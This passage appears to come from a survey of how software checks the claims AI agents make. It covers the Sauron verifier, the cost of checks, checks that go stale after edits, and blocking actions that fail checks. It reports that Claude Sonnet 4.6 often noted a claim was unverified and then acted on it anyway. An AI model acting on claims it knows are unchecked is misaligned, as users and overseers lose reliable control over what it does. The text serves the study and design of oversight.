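Software can compare figures directly, so it can detect that 60,000 and 45,000 differ without a model's opinion. For claims that need interpretation, it can use a checker that hasn't seen the reasoning behind them. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a system called Sauron that does both when it reviews a finished run. One model looks for evidence and proposes claims about what the agent did. Software then retrieves the cited passage and compares exact values. It sends other claims to a separate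 model call that receives only the claim and the passage.

On 2,586 requirements judged by hand, Sauron identified the ones the agent had failed to meet with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best alternative. In another test, it caught 97% of planted failures and wrongly flagged 2% of clean runs. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the separate checker contributed. Such a checker may also miss the same errors as the first model, and it can't take into account a better passage that it wasn't given.

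### What checking costs

The time and money a check takes depend mostly on whether it needs a model. Basu's comparison with the log adds about 12 milliseconds to a reply. A CRG costs 4 to 7 cents per run with Qwen-3.8 27B, while Sauron cost about 3 dollars per run over 100 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. StateGraph used 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per test case, compared with 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds for ordinary retrieval. ProvenanceTrace took an average of 161 seconds to answer a simple question, such as when the Second World War began, and check the roughly four claims in its answer.

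Few users would wait that long after every message. Software could run the quick comparisons on every claim and save the slow checks for claims on which a lot depends, using the dependencies field to identify them. In the grant example, three shares and all the spending plans depend on the cap, so it is worth checking the cap on the funder's page before anyone drafts a budget and checking the partners' names in the draft later.

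### Checks that go out of date

A correct check can become outdated within a few messages. In Alglave and Cousot's example, an agent helps a woman renew her passport and records that her draft is ready. She then edits a required field. The agent's context still contains the successful check, but that check applies only to the earlier draft.

Suppose the model counts nine pages in the grant application and records that the draft fits the ten-page limit. The user then adds a two-page work plan. The limit still applies, but the earlier count no longer supports the claim that the draft fits. The software could reopen that claim after the edit if the record included the version of the draft that was checked, rather than only the word "checked".

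Changes outside the conversation are harder to detect. If the funder lowers the cap after the model has read the page, nothing in the context changes, so no dependency triggers an update. The date of the check at least shows how old the information is, and the software can require another check of the page before the user submits the application.

### Warnings that a model reads and ignores

A correct status doesn't help if the model ignores it. In Kwon's access test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often mentioned that a claim was unverified and then acted on it anyway.

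Models have similar trouble when they have to notice for themselves that a claim is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which later information undermines an earlier claim without mentioning it. In one, a user says that they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then asked whether the user still cycled, requested a bicycle maintenance plan as if they did, and asked for a commuting plan without mentioning either fact. The best model they tested got 55.2% of such questions right. Systems often retrieved the newer information and still didn't act on it. Status labels, which these models lacked, might have helped, but StateGraph scored only 52.0% on the same scenarios.

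Alternatively, software can act on the status. Basu's system has a strict setting that blocks any reply in which a claim contradicts a receipt. StateGraph can send a planned action back for revision when one of its conditions no longer holds. Alglave and Cousot prove that a run will comply with a policy if the software blocks every action that fails its checks, the checks are strict enough for the policy, and the records are accurate. Whoever builds the system is responsible for the accuracy of the records. Neither Basu nor Wang and colleagues report whether blocking led to better results.

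The software must also be selective about which unchecked claims stop the work. If all of them did, an unchecked deadline would halt the grant application, even though the user supplied the date and probably knows it. The software could instead refuse to produce a final budget while the shares are marked for recalculation, and ask the user to confirm the deadline before submission.
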